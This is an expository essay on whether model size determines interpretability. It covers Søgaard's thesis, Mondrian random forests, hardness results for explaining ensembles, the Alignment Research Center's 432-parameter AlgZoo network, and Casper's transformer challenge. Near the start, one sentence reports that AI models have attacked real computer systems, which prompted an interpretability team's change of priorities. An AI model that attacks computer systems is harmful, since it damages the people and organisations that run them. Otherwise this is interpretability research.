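Researchers can sometimes explain one ability of a very large model without explaining the rest. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism consists of circles on which the count starts over after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. This gives a general explanation for one class of outputs, but almost everything the model does lies outside that class.

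Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned substantially towards research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed direction partly to meet urgent needs, such as investigating why models have attacked real computer systems, so the change does not show that a complete explanation is impossible.

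### Short summaries and faithful ones

Søgaard argues that any brief explanation of a large network has to leave things out, just as a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* does. The shorter the explanation, the easier it is to understand, but the less faithful it is to what the network does. On this view, researchers who find a short explanation have understood a simpler stand-in, while the network itself remains opaque.

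The five-term formula for modular addition misses 5 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula's scores in place of the network's own, the loss on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The formula is therefore better at addition than the network, but it is not a perfect copy, which would have had the same loss. Anyone who wants to know how confident the network is, or when it might make a rare mistake, needs the missing details. But inference-opacity is about why the network gives the output it does, and the formula leaves out very little of that. The majority rule for the classifier with a million parameters leaves out nothing, so a short summary of a large model can be faithful.

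Yip and colleagues could confirm that their summary was accurate to within 5 per cent only by running the hidden layer on every possible input. This is feasible with a few thousand pairs of numbers, but not with all the texts that someone might give a language model. For a language model, researchers would have to rely on what they could deduce from the weights, and even in this simple case the guarantee deduced that way was about ten times looser or more.

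The sparse models fit Søgaard's description better. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by adding connections, which is the trade-off between short and faithful summaries. Still, a sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many connections as a dense one to reach the same accuracy. The faithfulness lost by shortening a summary therefore depends on how a network's connections are arranged, not just on how many parameters it has.

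Ordinary language models still take a lot of work to explain. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a model with 35 billion parameters. According to inneratom-ai, cutting the number from 4,096 to 320 for each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. That is a faithful summary by most standards, but a person would still have to follow 320 neurons in every layer to explain a single token.

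## Online random forests and other models that vote

A language model can be hard to follow even when each of its neurons is easy to understand, because it has so many. Random forests raise the same problem with more familiar parts. A random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the votes of several simpler base models, in this case decision trees. Søgaard gives one kind, the online random forest, as an example of a large model that people usually consider transparent. If they are right, size is not enough to make a model opaque. The small-model hypothesis would be false if a small forest turned out to be opaque.

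### Three trees for recognizing orchids

A single decision tree tends to fit noise in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by training many trees under slightly different conditions. Typically, each tree gets its own random sample of the training examples and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. The trees then make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the forest takes a majority vote.

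*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a forest of three trees that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. The forest uses four yes/no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (sending out new shoots sideways). The paper's explanations for two of the plants are enough to work out the forest's output for all 16 possible plants. That output follows a short rule, which classifies a plant as a Cattleya if it is sympodial and has either fragrant flowers or both large flowers and one or two leaves.

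A reader would not find this rule by reading the trees separately. A fragrant, sympodial plant always gets at least two of the three votes, so those two features are a sufficient reason for the output "Cattleya". But they do not guarantee the votes of any particular pair of trees, because the trees that make up the majority vary with the plant's leaves and flower size. Unlike a single tree, a forest has no one path that a reader can cite as the explanation, so Audemard and colleagues describe forests as much less interpretable than decision trees.

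### How a Mondrian forest grows

Most popular random forests train on the whole dataset at once. An online forest learns from examples as they arrive, without starting again each time. The version that Søgaard cites comes from Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2014), in *Mondrian Forests*. Their algorithm treats each training example as a point whose coordinates are its features, and draws a tree as follows:

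1. Find the smallest box that encloses all the points, and add up the lengths of its sides.
2. Draw a random waiting time, which on average is one divided by that sum. If the wait would take the tree past a time limit, called its lifetime, stop and make the box a leaf.
3. Otherwise, choose one of the features at random, favouring those along which the box is longer, and cut the box at a random place along that feature.
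4. Repeat the procedure for the points on each side of the cut, with the clock running on from the time of the cut.

For example, if the box is 0.6 wide and 0.2 high, the average wait is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the cut is three times as likely to divide the width as the height. The cuts produce nested rectangles, rather like a painting by Piet Mondrian.

The class labels do not affect where the cuts fall, but in practice they affect when cutting stops, because the algorithm does not cut a box while all its points have the same label. Each tree gives every class a probability based on the labels in the leaf, adjusted towards those in the larger boxes around it. The forest averages these probabilities, so a tree can divide its vote between classes.

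Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use an example with two features to show how a tree changes. The tree starts with two points, *a* and *b*, separated by a cut at 0.23 on the second feature, made at time 2.42. Then a third point, *c*, arrives outside the box around *a* and *b*. The algorithm draws a waiting time for the extra space needed to reach *c* and gets 1.01. Because this is earlier than 2.42, the algorithm makes a new cut, at 0.75 on the first feature, and inserts it above the old one. If the wait had been longer than 2.42, the algorithm would have kept the old cut at the top and extended it into the new space.

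The next point, *d*, falls on the same side of the new cut as *a* and *b*. This time the algorithm extends the old cut, which puts *d* with *b*, and then separates the two with a cut at 0.47 on the first feature. As far as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues know, earlier online trees could only grow by splitting their leaves.

### The size of the forests in the paper

The experiments used 100 trees per forest and four datasets of 1,400 to 15,000 training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set no limit on the trees' lifetime, so the algorithm kept splitting nodes until every leaf contained only one class.

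The largest dataset has 15,000 examples of the 26 letters of the alphabet. A tree needs at least 25 split rules to give every letter its own leaf, and can have at most 14,999, which would give every example its own leaf. The forest of 100 trees therefore had between 2,500 and 1.5 million split rules. It is very unlikely to have been near the minimum, because the algorithm places its cuts without using the labels. With an average of 500 rules per tree, the forest would have 50,000, which is large by Søgaard's standard.

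A shorter lifetime would keep the trees small, but Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet (2017) prove in *Universal consistency and minimax rates for online Mondrian Forests* that a forest with a fixed, finite lifetime can keep making mistakes however much data it trains on, even on a problem that a perfect classifier could solve. Their version lets the lifetime increase without limit as data arrive, but slowly enough that the leaves still fill up with examples. Its error rate approaches the lowest possible one. An online forest can therefore be small early in training, but it has to keep growing if it is to continue learning.

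### Whether the order of the data matters

Søgaard uses online random forests to argue that instrumentality and incrementality do not make a model opaque, even together. This answers the objection that, although no single property except size makes a network opaque, several properties might do so in combination. Søgaard's table lists five learning algorithms, including online random forests, that are all large, instrumental and incremental. Søgaard draws the conclusion because small online forests are "clearly inference-transparent".

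Mondrian forests fit this argument less well than the table suggests. They learn incrementally, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues show that each possible tree is as likely under online training as under training on all the data at once, whatever the order of the examples. Mourtada and colleagues also describe the online algorithm as matching its batch counterpart.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for ID5R, which always builds the same tree from the same data. Two runs of the Mondrian algorithm will almost certainly produce different trees, because the cuts are random. But an expert learns nothing about the order of the training examples from a finished Mondrian forest, since every order was equally likely to produce it. With the perceptron for product reviews, by contrast, an expert can tell from the weights which of its two reviews came first.

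The algorithm also makes it fairly easy to explain how the data led to a particular split rule. The positions of the points set the range in which the cut could fall, and a random draw set its place in that range. Explaining why the cut is at 0.23 and not at 0.31 would require a record of the random numbers. As with the random starting points of k-means, any training-opacity comes from chance, not from the order of the data.

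Mondrian forests are also probably not instrumental. Each split rule compares one input feature with a threshold, like the rule about people's height in one of Søgaard's small transparent trees. The only internal variables without a given meaning are the outputs of the individual trees, and these are still probabilities of the classes that the forest predicts. They are much closer to concepts people have named than the hidden units in a neural network are.

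The lack of order effects does little to weaken Søgaard's argument, which already holds that a model's history cannot affect how hard its present state is to explain. The doubt about instrumentality matters more. A small forest is transparent partly because its rules are about things people can name, so it is not good evidence about a small model that relies heavily on variables nobody can name.

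### Are large forests transparent?

Søgaard's remarks about forests seem to conflict with the thesis about size. Søgaard marks online random forests as large in the table but introduces them in the text as an algorithm usually considered inference-transparent.

Treating the remark as a report of other people's opinion, which may be wrong, would remove the conflict. On this reading, small forests are transparent, large ones are opaque, and people who call forests transparent are thinking of small ones or have not thought about size. This is consistent, but the usual opinion then counts against Søgaard's thesis instead of supporting it.

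It is also questionable whether this is the usual opinion. Leo Breiman, whose 2001 article introduced the standard version of random forests, graded both single trees and forests in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, an essay from the same year. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability. Forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because it is so difficult to work out how 100 trees produced a vote.

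Later researchers mostly agree with Breiman. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, write that forests are "known to lack in interpretability". Zerilli puts large ensembles in the middle, as intelligible but not fathomable. Søgaard's article mentions that people commonly call stacked ensembles opaque. A stacked ensemble differs from a forest mainly in using another trained model to combine the base models' outputs.

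If most large forests are opaque, they are not counterexamples to the sufficiency claim. Even then, Søgaard needs a reason to think that small forests are transparent, and the article gives no example of one that is.

### Counting combinations of leaves

Suppose a forest has three trees, each with four leaves and three split rules, for nine rules in all. Every input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of leaves. An expert could write out all 64 in an hour or two, cross out those whose conditions contradict each other, and look for a pattern in the rest. The orchids would be easier still, because there are only 16 possible plants. This is a good reason to call such a forest transparent, on either reading of "in general".

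Mondrian forests make the expert's task a little harder. The first split in an ordinary tree uses a feature that helps to predict the class, but in a Mondrian tree it may use an irrelevant one. Before citing a split as a reason, an expert therefore has to check whether both sides lead to much the same output. Irrelevant features also hurt the forests' performance on a DNA dataset with 180 features, where they did worse than standard forests but improved when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept only the 60 most relevant features.

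Each cut also applies only inside the box that contained the training points. If a new input falls outside these boxes, the algorithm averages over every way the tree could have grown to include it. With nine split rules, an expert could still work through such cases, but would have to do more than follow if-else statements.

A forest of 100 trees with ten leaves each has only 900 split rules, about as many as a conventional spam filter has parameters. But it has up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, too many for any person or computer to list.

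The number of combinations that can occur is usually much smaller, and depends on how the rules are spread over the features. If all 900 rules are about a single numerical feature, such as a person's age, they divide its range into at most 901 intervals. An expert could plot the forest's output as a graph with at most 901 steps and understand it at a glance. If the rules are spread evenly over 16 features, the number in the letter dataset, they can divide the space of inputs into about 10²⁸ cells. This second forest may have no such simple picture, even though it has the same number of rules and trees as the first.

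A forest with an enormous number of combinations is not necessarily opaque. If 1,001 trees each test a single, different yes/no feature, the forest can compute the majority rule from the naive Bayes example, which takes one sentence to state. More generally, when every tree uses just one feature, each feature contributes separately to the vote, and an expert can read these contributions one at a time. Forests become harder to understand when trees combine several features, because the effect of one feature then depends on others in a different way in each tree.

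An expert who wants to explain only one output can also ignore most of the combinations. In the forest of 100 trees with ten leaves each, an input goes through three or four tests per tree if the trees are balanced, or about 350 in total. At one test per second, checking them takes about six minutes. But the expert then has 100 votes and 100 short lists of conditions, many of them overlapping. The expert can report that 62 trees voted yes and 38 voted no, which describes how the forest reached its output but not which features of the input mattered.

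### Which explanations a computer can find quickly

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a computer can reduce those 100 lists to something short in a reasonable time. It uses computational interpretability, a notion Barceló and colleagues introduced in 2020. By this standard, a type of model is interpretable if a computer can efficiently generate explanations of its outputs. Bassan and colleagues distinguish this from the more common approach, which is about what humans understand.

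They study five questions about a model's output for a given input. The rule for orchids gives the answers for a plant that has all four features and that the forest therefore classifies as a Cattleya.

| Question | Answer for the orchid |
|---|---|
| Does a given set of features guarantee the output? | Being fragrant and sympodial does |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | The same two features |
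| What is the smallest number of features whose change could reverse it? | One, because the plant need only stop being sympodial |
| If some features stay fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | In 5 out of 8 cases, if only "sympodial" stays fixed |
| How much does each feature contribute? | Sympodial 0.43, fragrant 0.14, leaves 0.06, flower size 0.06 |

The contributions in the last row are Shapley values. To calculate them, suppose someone learns the plant's four features one at a time and, after each one, updates an estimate of the probability that the forest will output "Cattleya". A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this estimate when the person learns that feature, over all possible orders of the four features. The calculation treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely for each unknown feature, so the estimate starts at 5/16, or 0.31. It ends at 1, and the four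 values add up to the difference.

Anyone can answer these questions by hand when a model has four features. Bassan and colleagues ask how the work grows with the model's size. They call a question tractable if an algorithm can answer it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Other questions are hard, meaning that no such algorithm exists if certain standard assumptions are true. The best known of these assumptions is P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

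| Question | One tree | Fixed number of trees | Any number of trees | One linear model | Fixed number of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Tractable | Tractable | Hard | Tractable | Hard from two |
| Smallest guarantee | Hard | Hard | Harder | Tractable | Harder from five |
| Fewest changes | Tractable | Tractable | Hard | Tractable | Hard from two |
| How often | Tractable | Tractable | Hard | Hard | Hard |
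| Contributions | Tractable | Tractable | Hard | Hard | Hard |

"Harder" means that the question would probably stay hard even for a computer that could instantly solve ordinary hard problems of this kind. For one linear model, the smallest guarantee can be found efficiently, and Marques-Silva and colleagues used this result to find the shortest sufficient reasons for naive Bayes.

Combining models therefore makes most of these questions harder than they are for the base models, which agrees with Breiman's grades. The exception is neural networks, for which Bassan and colleagues find no gap in difficulty between one model and an ensemble, because several networks are easy to merge into one larger network that computes the vote.

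### Many small trees or a few large ones

Bassan and colleagues prove that a forest can be hard to explain even when each of its trees is tiny. All five questions stay hard when every base model is smaller than some fixed size, as long as there can be any number of them.

For the first question, the proof starts from the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true in every possible case. The formula consists of many short clauses joined by "or", such as "(A and B and not C) or (B and D and E) or …". Each clause becomes a tree with three split rules that votes 1 if the clause is true. If there are *m* clauses, adding *m* − 1 trees that always vote 1 makes a single true clause enough for a majority, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether the forest's output is guaranteed even with no features fixed therefore requires solving the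 original problem. Every tree is easy to read, so the difficulty must come from combining their votes.

Limiting the number of trees does help. To test whether some fixed features guarantee an output, a computer can pick one leaf from each tree, check that the leaves' conditions are compatible with each other and with the fixed features, and count the votes. If any compatible choice reverses the output, the features don't guarantee it. With *k* trees of *m* leaves, there are at most *mᵏ* choices to try, which is manageable when *k* is small. A similar search answers three of the other questions, but finding the smallest guarantee is hard even for a single tree.

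These results imply that two forests with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how hard they are for a computer to analyze. A forest of three trees with 1,000 split rules each has about a billion combinations of leaves, which an ordinary computer can work through. A forest of 1,000 trees with three split rules each has the same total of 3,000 split rules but up to 4¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 603 digits. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability matters.

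The same choice helps a person trace one output. If the trees are balanced, an input passes through about 30 tests in the forest of three large trees and 2,000 in the forest of 1,000 small ones. If "in general" means across all inputs, neither forest is likely to be transparent, since a billion combinations are far too many for a person to examine.

### Two linear models and a problem about sums

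The strongest challenge to the small-model hypothesis seems to come from a result about linear models. Søgaard and many others treat a small linear model as a standard example of transparency, but combining just two such models makes it hard to check whether an output is guaranteed.

Bassan and colleagues prove this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 13 and 21, and the target is 24. The ensemble has one yes/no feature for each number, where "yes" means the number is included in the sum. It also has two linear models. One votes 1 if the sum is below 23.5, and the other votes 1 if the sum is above 24.5. The ensemble outputs 1 if at least half of its models vote 1, so one vote is enough.

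Every whole number except 24 is below 23.5 or above 24.5, so the ensemble outputs 1 unless the chosen numbers add up to 24. It outputs 0 for only one of the 16 possible inputs, because only 4 + 7 + 13 equals 24. If the target were 23 and both thresholds were one lower, the ensemble would always output 1, because no choice of these numbers adds up to 23.

Suppose that no numbers are included, so the output is 1. If every feature is free to change, the output is guaranteed to stay 1 only if no choice of numbers adds up to the target. A fast way to check this for every pair of linear models would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem, which computer scientists have long known to be hard.

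Finding the smallest guarantee is hard with the same pair of models, since asking whether it contains no features is the same question. Bassan and colleagues use five linear models to show that finding the smallest guarantee belongs to the harder category in the table.

### Why this is not yet a small opaque model

An ensemble of two linear models can have very few parameters. The one above has ten, because each model has four weights and a threshold. If hardness meant opacity, small opaque models would be easy to find.

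But these theorems describe what happens as models grow and do not apply to any single model. They rule out a method that works for every ensemble and stays fast as the ensembles get larger. With four features, a person can check all 16 inputs in a minute, and a computer can quickly check the roughly one billion inputs that 30 features allow. The hard forests with tiny trees are not small models either, because the number of trees has to grow with the formula.

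With two linear models, the weights also have to become very large. A computer can solve a subset-sum problem by taking the numbers one at a time and keeping a list of the totals it can reach. With 100 numbers below 1,000, there are fewer than 100,000 possible totals, so the search takes at most about ten million steps. The method becomes too slow only when the numbers have so many digits that almost every subset has a different total. Each additional digit makes the model's description longer without adding parameters.

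Such an ensemble would still be a small model even with large weights. Two linear models with 100 features each have 202 parameters in total, which would fit on a few printed pages even if every weight had 30 digits. More importantly, people can explain the ensemble. An expert who sees that the two models have opposite weights, and thresholds on either side of 24, can say that the ensemble outputs 0 if the chosen numbers add up to exactly 24 and outputs 1 otherwise. This rule fully explains every output, and it would be just as short with 100 features.

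The expert may not know whether the ensemble ever outputs 0, but people can understand a rule without knowing whether anything satisfies it. For centuries, mathematicians have understood what an odd perfect number would be (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) without knowing whether any exist. Someone who reads "in general" very strictly could still insist that understanding the model includes knowing whether it ever outputs 0.

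People regard linear models as among the easiest to understand, but even a single linear model can be hard for a computer to analyze. If its weights are large, it is hard to calculate the proportion of cases in which the output stays the same when some features change. An expert who can say which features push the output up, and by how much, does not usually need that exact proportion.

Hard questions are also often easier in practice than the theorems suggest, because hardness theorems concern the worst cases. Audemard and colleagues tested their methods on forests for 15 datasets, including one of 25 trees that predicted which students would find jobs and one of 85 trees that distinguished handwritten fours from nines. Their software could find the shortest sufficient reason within ten minutes for only ten inputs, all from the same dataset. But it easily found sufficient reasons from which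 no feature could be dropped, although this problem is also hard in theory. They also introduced a looser kind of explanation that guarantees the votes of a majority of the trees. It may include unnecessary features, as it would for the orchids, but a simple algorithm finds it quickly.

An explanation that a computer finds quickly can still be useless to a person. Izza and colleagues note that logic-based software can now analyse large forests efficiently, but that the explanations it produces are often well beyond the cognitive limits of the people who must use them. Similarly, four of the five questions about a decision tree with a million leaves are tractable, and a computer could answer them almost at once, but no person could keep the whole tree in mind.

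## A recurrent network with 432 parameters

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny neural networks that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes a stronger candidate for a small opaque model than any of those ensembles. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks with numbers. The largest one that the center thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers also worked hard on one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

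### Finding the second-largest number

The network reads a list of numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, counting from zero. For the list 3, 5, 4, the right answer is position 2, where the 4 is.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Between steps it keeps one number for each hidden unit, and these numbers make up its state, *h*. For a list x₀, x₁, … of *n* numbers, the network computes:

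- h₀ = 0 at the start;
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ) for each number in turn;
- scores = C hₙ after the last number.

The weights in A carry the old state forward, those in b bring in the new number, and those in C turn the final state into a score for each position. The network outputs the position with the highest score. With *d* hidden units, A has *d*² weights, b has *d* and C has *nd*.

| Hidden units | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy on random numbers | Does the centre understand it? |
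|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Only in part |

The centre also built a version of the smallest network by hand that never makes a mistake. All its weights are 1 or −1. On the list 3, 5, it works like this:

1. It reads the 3. The first unit gets 3 and the second gets −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the state is (3, 0).
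2. It reads the 5. The first unit subtracts its old value from the new number and gets 5 − 3 = 2. The second does the reverse and gets 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The state is now (2, 0).
3. It scores position 0 as the first unit minus the second, which is 2, and position 1 as the second minus the first, which is −2. It outputs position 0, where the 3 is.

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The score for position 0 is x₁ − x₀ and the score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

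The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less tidy. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that vary across six regions of possible inputs. In the two regions where x₀ and x₁ can be almost equal, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are extremely close.

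### Explaining a network by deducing its accuracy

The centre treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of how well the network performs. It calls the estimate "mechanistic" if someone deduces it from the network's weights and structure, rather than by running the network on random lists and counting the right answers. A mechanistic estimate can be poor, such as a guess, made before any analysis, that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10 per cent of the time. The centre has two ways of judging whether an estimate is good enough.

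One way to test a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat here because the networks take so little computing to run. Testing the 432-parameter network on ten thousand random lists would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. That takes about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. A single mechanistic estimate might be close by luck, so the centre adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered versions of the network. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match.

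The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the conjecture behind this standard, called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice, can always do at least as well as sampling.

The other standard, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check with even odds adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the network's real accuracy adds more. The centre calls a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, would be ten bits of optimization.

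| What the explanation of the ten-parameter network checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four of the regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ nearly agree in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate is almost exact, so nothing needs to be added to it. The centre thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits, because it probably had to push a₀ and a₁ together in the two regions where they nearly agree. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but little about this network is left to explain.

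### From 32 parameters to 432

For the 32-parameter network, the centre no longer considered it adequate to check every region separately. Its researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that were roughly as efficient as sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network, but they learned enough to build a better one by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

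Checking a network with 432 parameters region by region is infeasible. Its sixteen units can be on or off in up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations over ten steps. Many of these never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain, which is 13,824 at 32 bits per weight.

The researchers looked instead for hidden units with a recognizable job. They found that units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 4 records how far the newest number exceeds the previous maximum, and at the next step unit 2 adds this rise to its own value. Unit 7 records how far the newest number falls short of the maximum. On the list 3, 5, 4, they take approximately these values:

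| Number just read | Unit 2: maximum before this number | Unit 4: rise in the maximum | Unit 7: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 6 resembles unit 7 but leaves out the number just before the newest one, and unit 1 leaves out the number before that. Both therefore compare the newest number with a maximum that excludes one number. Such maxima are useful because excluding a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case it drops to the second-largest. In the list 3, 5, 4, the maximum is still 5 without the 3 or the 4, but it drops to 4 without the 5.

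The centre extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. Each maximum also includes zero, so it loses information when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive. This happens in about 1 per cent of random lists and may account for many of the errors.

The hand-built network needs 22 hidden units, which gives it 726 parameters. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, and people understand it because they designed it. The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot have the same layout, and the researchers could not match most of its units to units in the hand-built network.

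The five decoded units have few strong connections to the rest of the network, while most of the other eleven have many. The formulas for the five are approximate, and the errors matter more as the units become more complex. The centre calls its explanation incomplete because it has not turned these findings into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It would consider an estimate that matched sampling "a major research breakthrough".

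As in OpenAI's experiments with sparse transformers, the network's opacity seems to depend more on how densely its units are connected than on how many weights it has.

### What forum readers found

The centre published the 432-parameter network as a challenge, and readers took it up in the discussion below *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Each is roughly a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (or zero, if that is negative), with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these units, though nearer 95 per cent for some subsets. The reader had only a partial idea of how the network's weights produce this behaviour. They had not looked at the other ten units or worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

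Another reader, Martin Keane, set all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero. The network then got every answer right, so its usual mistakes must depend on the eight smaller numbers. Keane also found that removing almost any unit hurt accuracy badly.

According to Keane, the network's state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large then separates the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. The direction of the correction depends on which of the two came first.

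Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. They added that Keane seemed to be getting close. Keane then worked out which units are on at each step. This pattern is quite stable after the network receives a large number, so the remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation, which is much easier to study. But this calculation differs for every pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs.

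Keane was unsure whether this answered the request. It describes lists in which only two numbers matter, and the network makes no mistakes on those lists. Deducing the figure of 95.3 per cent requires including the other eight numbers.

No complete explanation seems to have appeared since. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Jacob Hilton, the centre's vice-president of research, still described the models as "uninterpreted" (Hilton, 2026). He proposed estimates that match sampling as a practical intermediate target before complete understanding, and warned that even this can be surprisingly hard.

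People may also struggle to agree on whether someone has reached it. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues acknowledged in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. They had hoped to replace it with a formal test, based on a stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by a certain margin, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Beating sampling would have been an imperfect test anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples more evenly than chance would, often beat sampling without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle itself.

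### A transformer without a short program

Researchers can also understand a network and still not find the short rule they wanted. In 2023, Stephen Casper set two challenges in mechanistic interpretability. In the second, a one-layer transformer takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on labels from a secret rule and asked others to find the rule and explain how the network works. The network's dimensions imply about 350,000 parameters, so it is too large to be an example of a small opaque model.

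Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn spent about 24 working hours on the network. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, they argue that recovering Casper's rule from the weights would be hopeless, because the network never learned it. When the 12,769 possible pairs are plotted as points in a square, the 1s form shapes. The network mostly memorized these shapes and filled in the gaps.

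The researchers could still explain how the network produces its outputs. It stores a value for each possible first number and each possible second number, adds the values for the two numbers it is given, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It does this twice, with different stored values, and outputs 1 if both totals pass. This explanation matches 91.5 per cent of the network's outputs. The researchers reached it by simplifying the network's attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each input gets, and they think this simplification causes most of the mismatch.

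The four lists of stored values hold 114 numbers each, for a total of 456, slightly more than the number of weights in the recurrent network. But each output depends on only four of these numbers, so an expert can explain that output with two additions and two comparisons. Like the lookup table with a million entries, the network is easy to explain one input at a time, even if no short statement covers every input. So the lack of a program does not make the network opaque on the more lenient reading of "in general".

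Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He agreed that failing to recover the rule was not a general defeat for interpretability, but thought it weakened some of the reasons for optimism about it. He also wanted to know why the network's mistakes cluster where the shapes have curved edges. Another researcher later disputed the idea that the network had no coherent algorithm, arguing that it sorts the rows of the picture into a few colour patterns. Four selected units, out of 1,024 hidden units, could reproduce 98.7 per cent of the network's outputs.

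### Is 432 a small number?

If size means the number of parameters, the recurrent network is small. A person could read all 432 parameters in about seven minutes, at one per second. The network has no more parameters than the conventional spam filters that Søgaard contrasts with large language models.

The network reuses its weights, so processing a list of ten numbers takes about 2,900 multiplications. A defender of the small-model hypothesis could point this out, and it is a fair explanation of why the network is hard to understand. But the number of multiplications measures the length of the computation, while Søgaard's thesis is about the size of the model.

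The centre understands the three networks less well as they grow from 10 parameters to 32 to 432. This is not clear support for Søgaard, because the lists they read also grow, from two numbers to three to ten. The networks share a design and a task, so the comparison is close to Søgaard's own method of adding one property to a transparent model, except that two properties change at once. A better comparison would use a network with 16 hidden units that reads lists of two numbers, which would have 304 parameters, and one with four hidden units that reads lists of ten, which would have only 60. If the second were harder to explain, the number of steps would matter more than the number of weights.

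A recurrent network is not necessarily opaque, as the ten-parameter network shows. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets some recurrent networks as machines with a few distinct states. For example, a machine that tracks whether a stream of digits has contained an odd or even number of 1s needs two states and switches between them at each 1. The paper calls a network's parameters "a complete but poor representation" of what it does, partly because reordering the hidden units changes the parameters but not the algorithm. The hidden units of the 432-parameter network can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. This network also has to store the sizes of numbers that can take any value, so a few states are unlikely to capture what it does.

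### A different standard from Søgaard's

The centre's failure to estimate the network's accuracy does not show that the network is inference-opaque, because experts can sometimes explain a model's outputs without knowing how often the model is right. For example, the rule behind the subset-sum ensemble explains every output, but with enough large numbers it could be very hard to deduce how often the ensemble outputs 0.

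A good estimate also does not guarantee that anyone understands the network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) presents a method that clearly beats sampling on wide networks with random weights and no recurrence. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any particular input. It describes how the outputs behave on average, but does not give a person a reason for any one of them. The centre says that its approach is ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not" interpretability.

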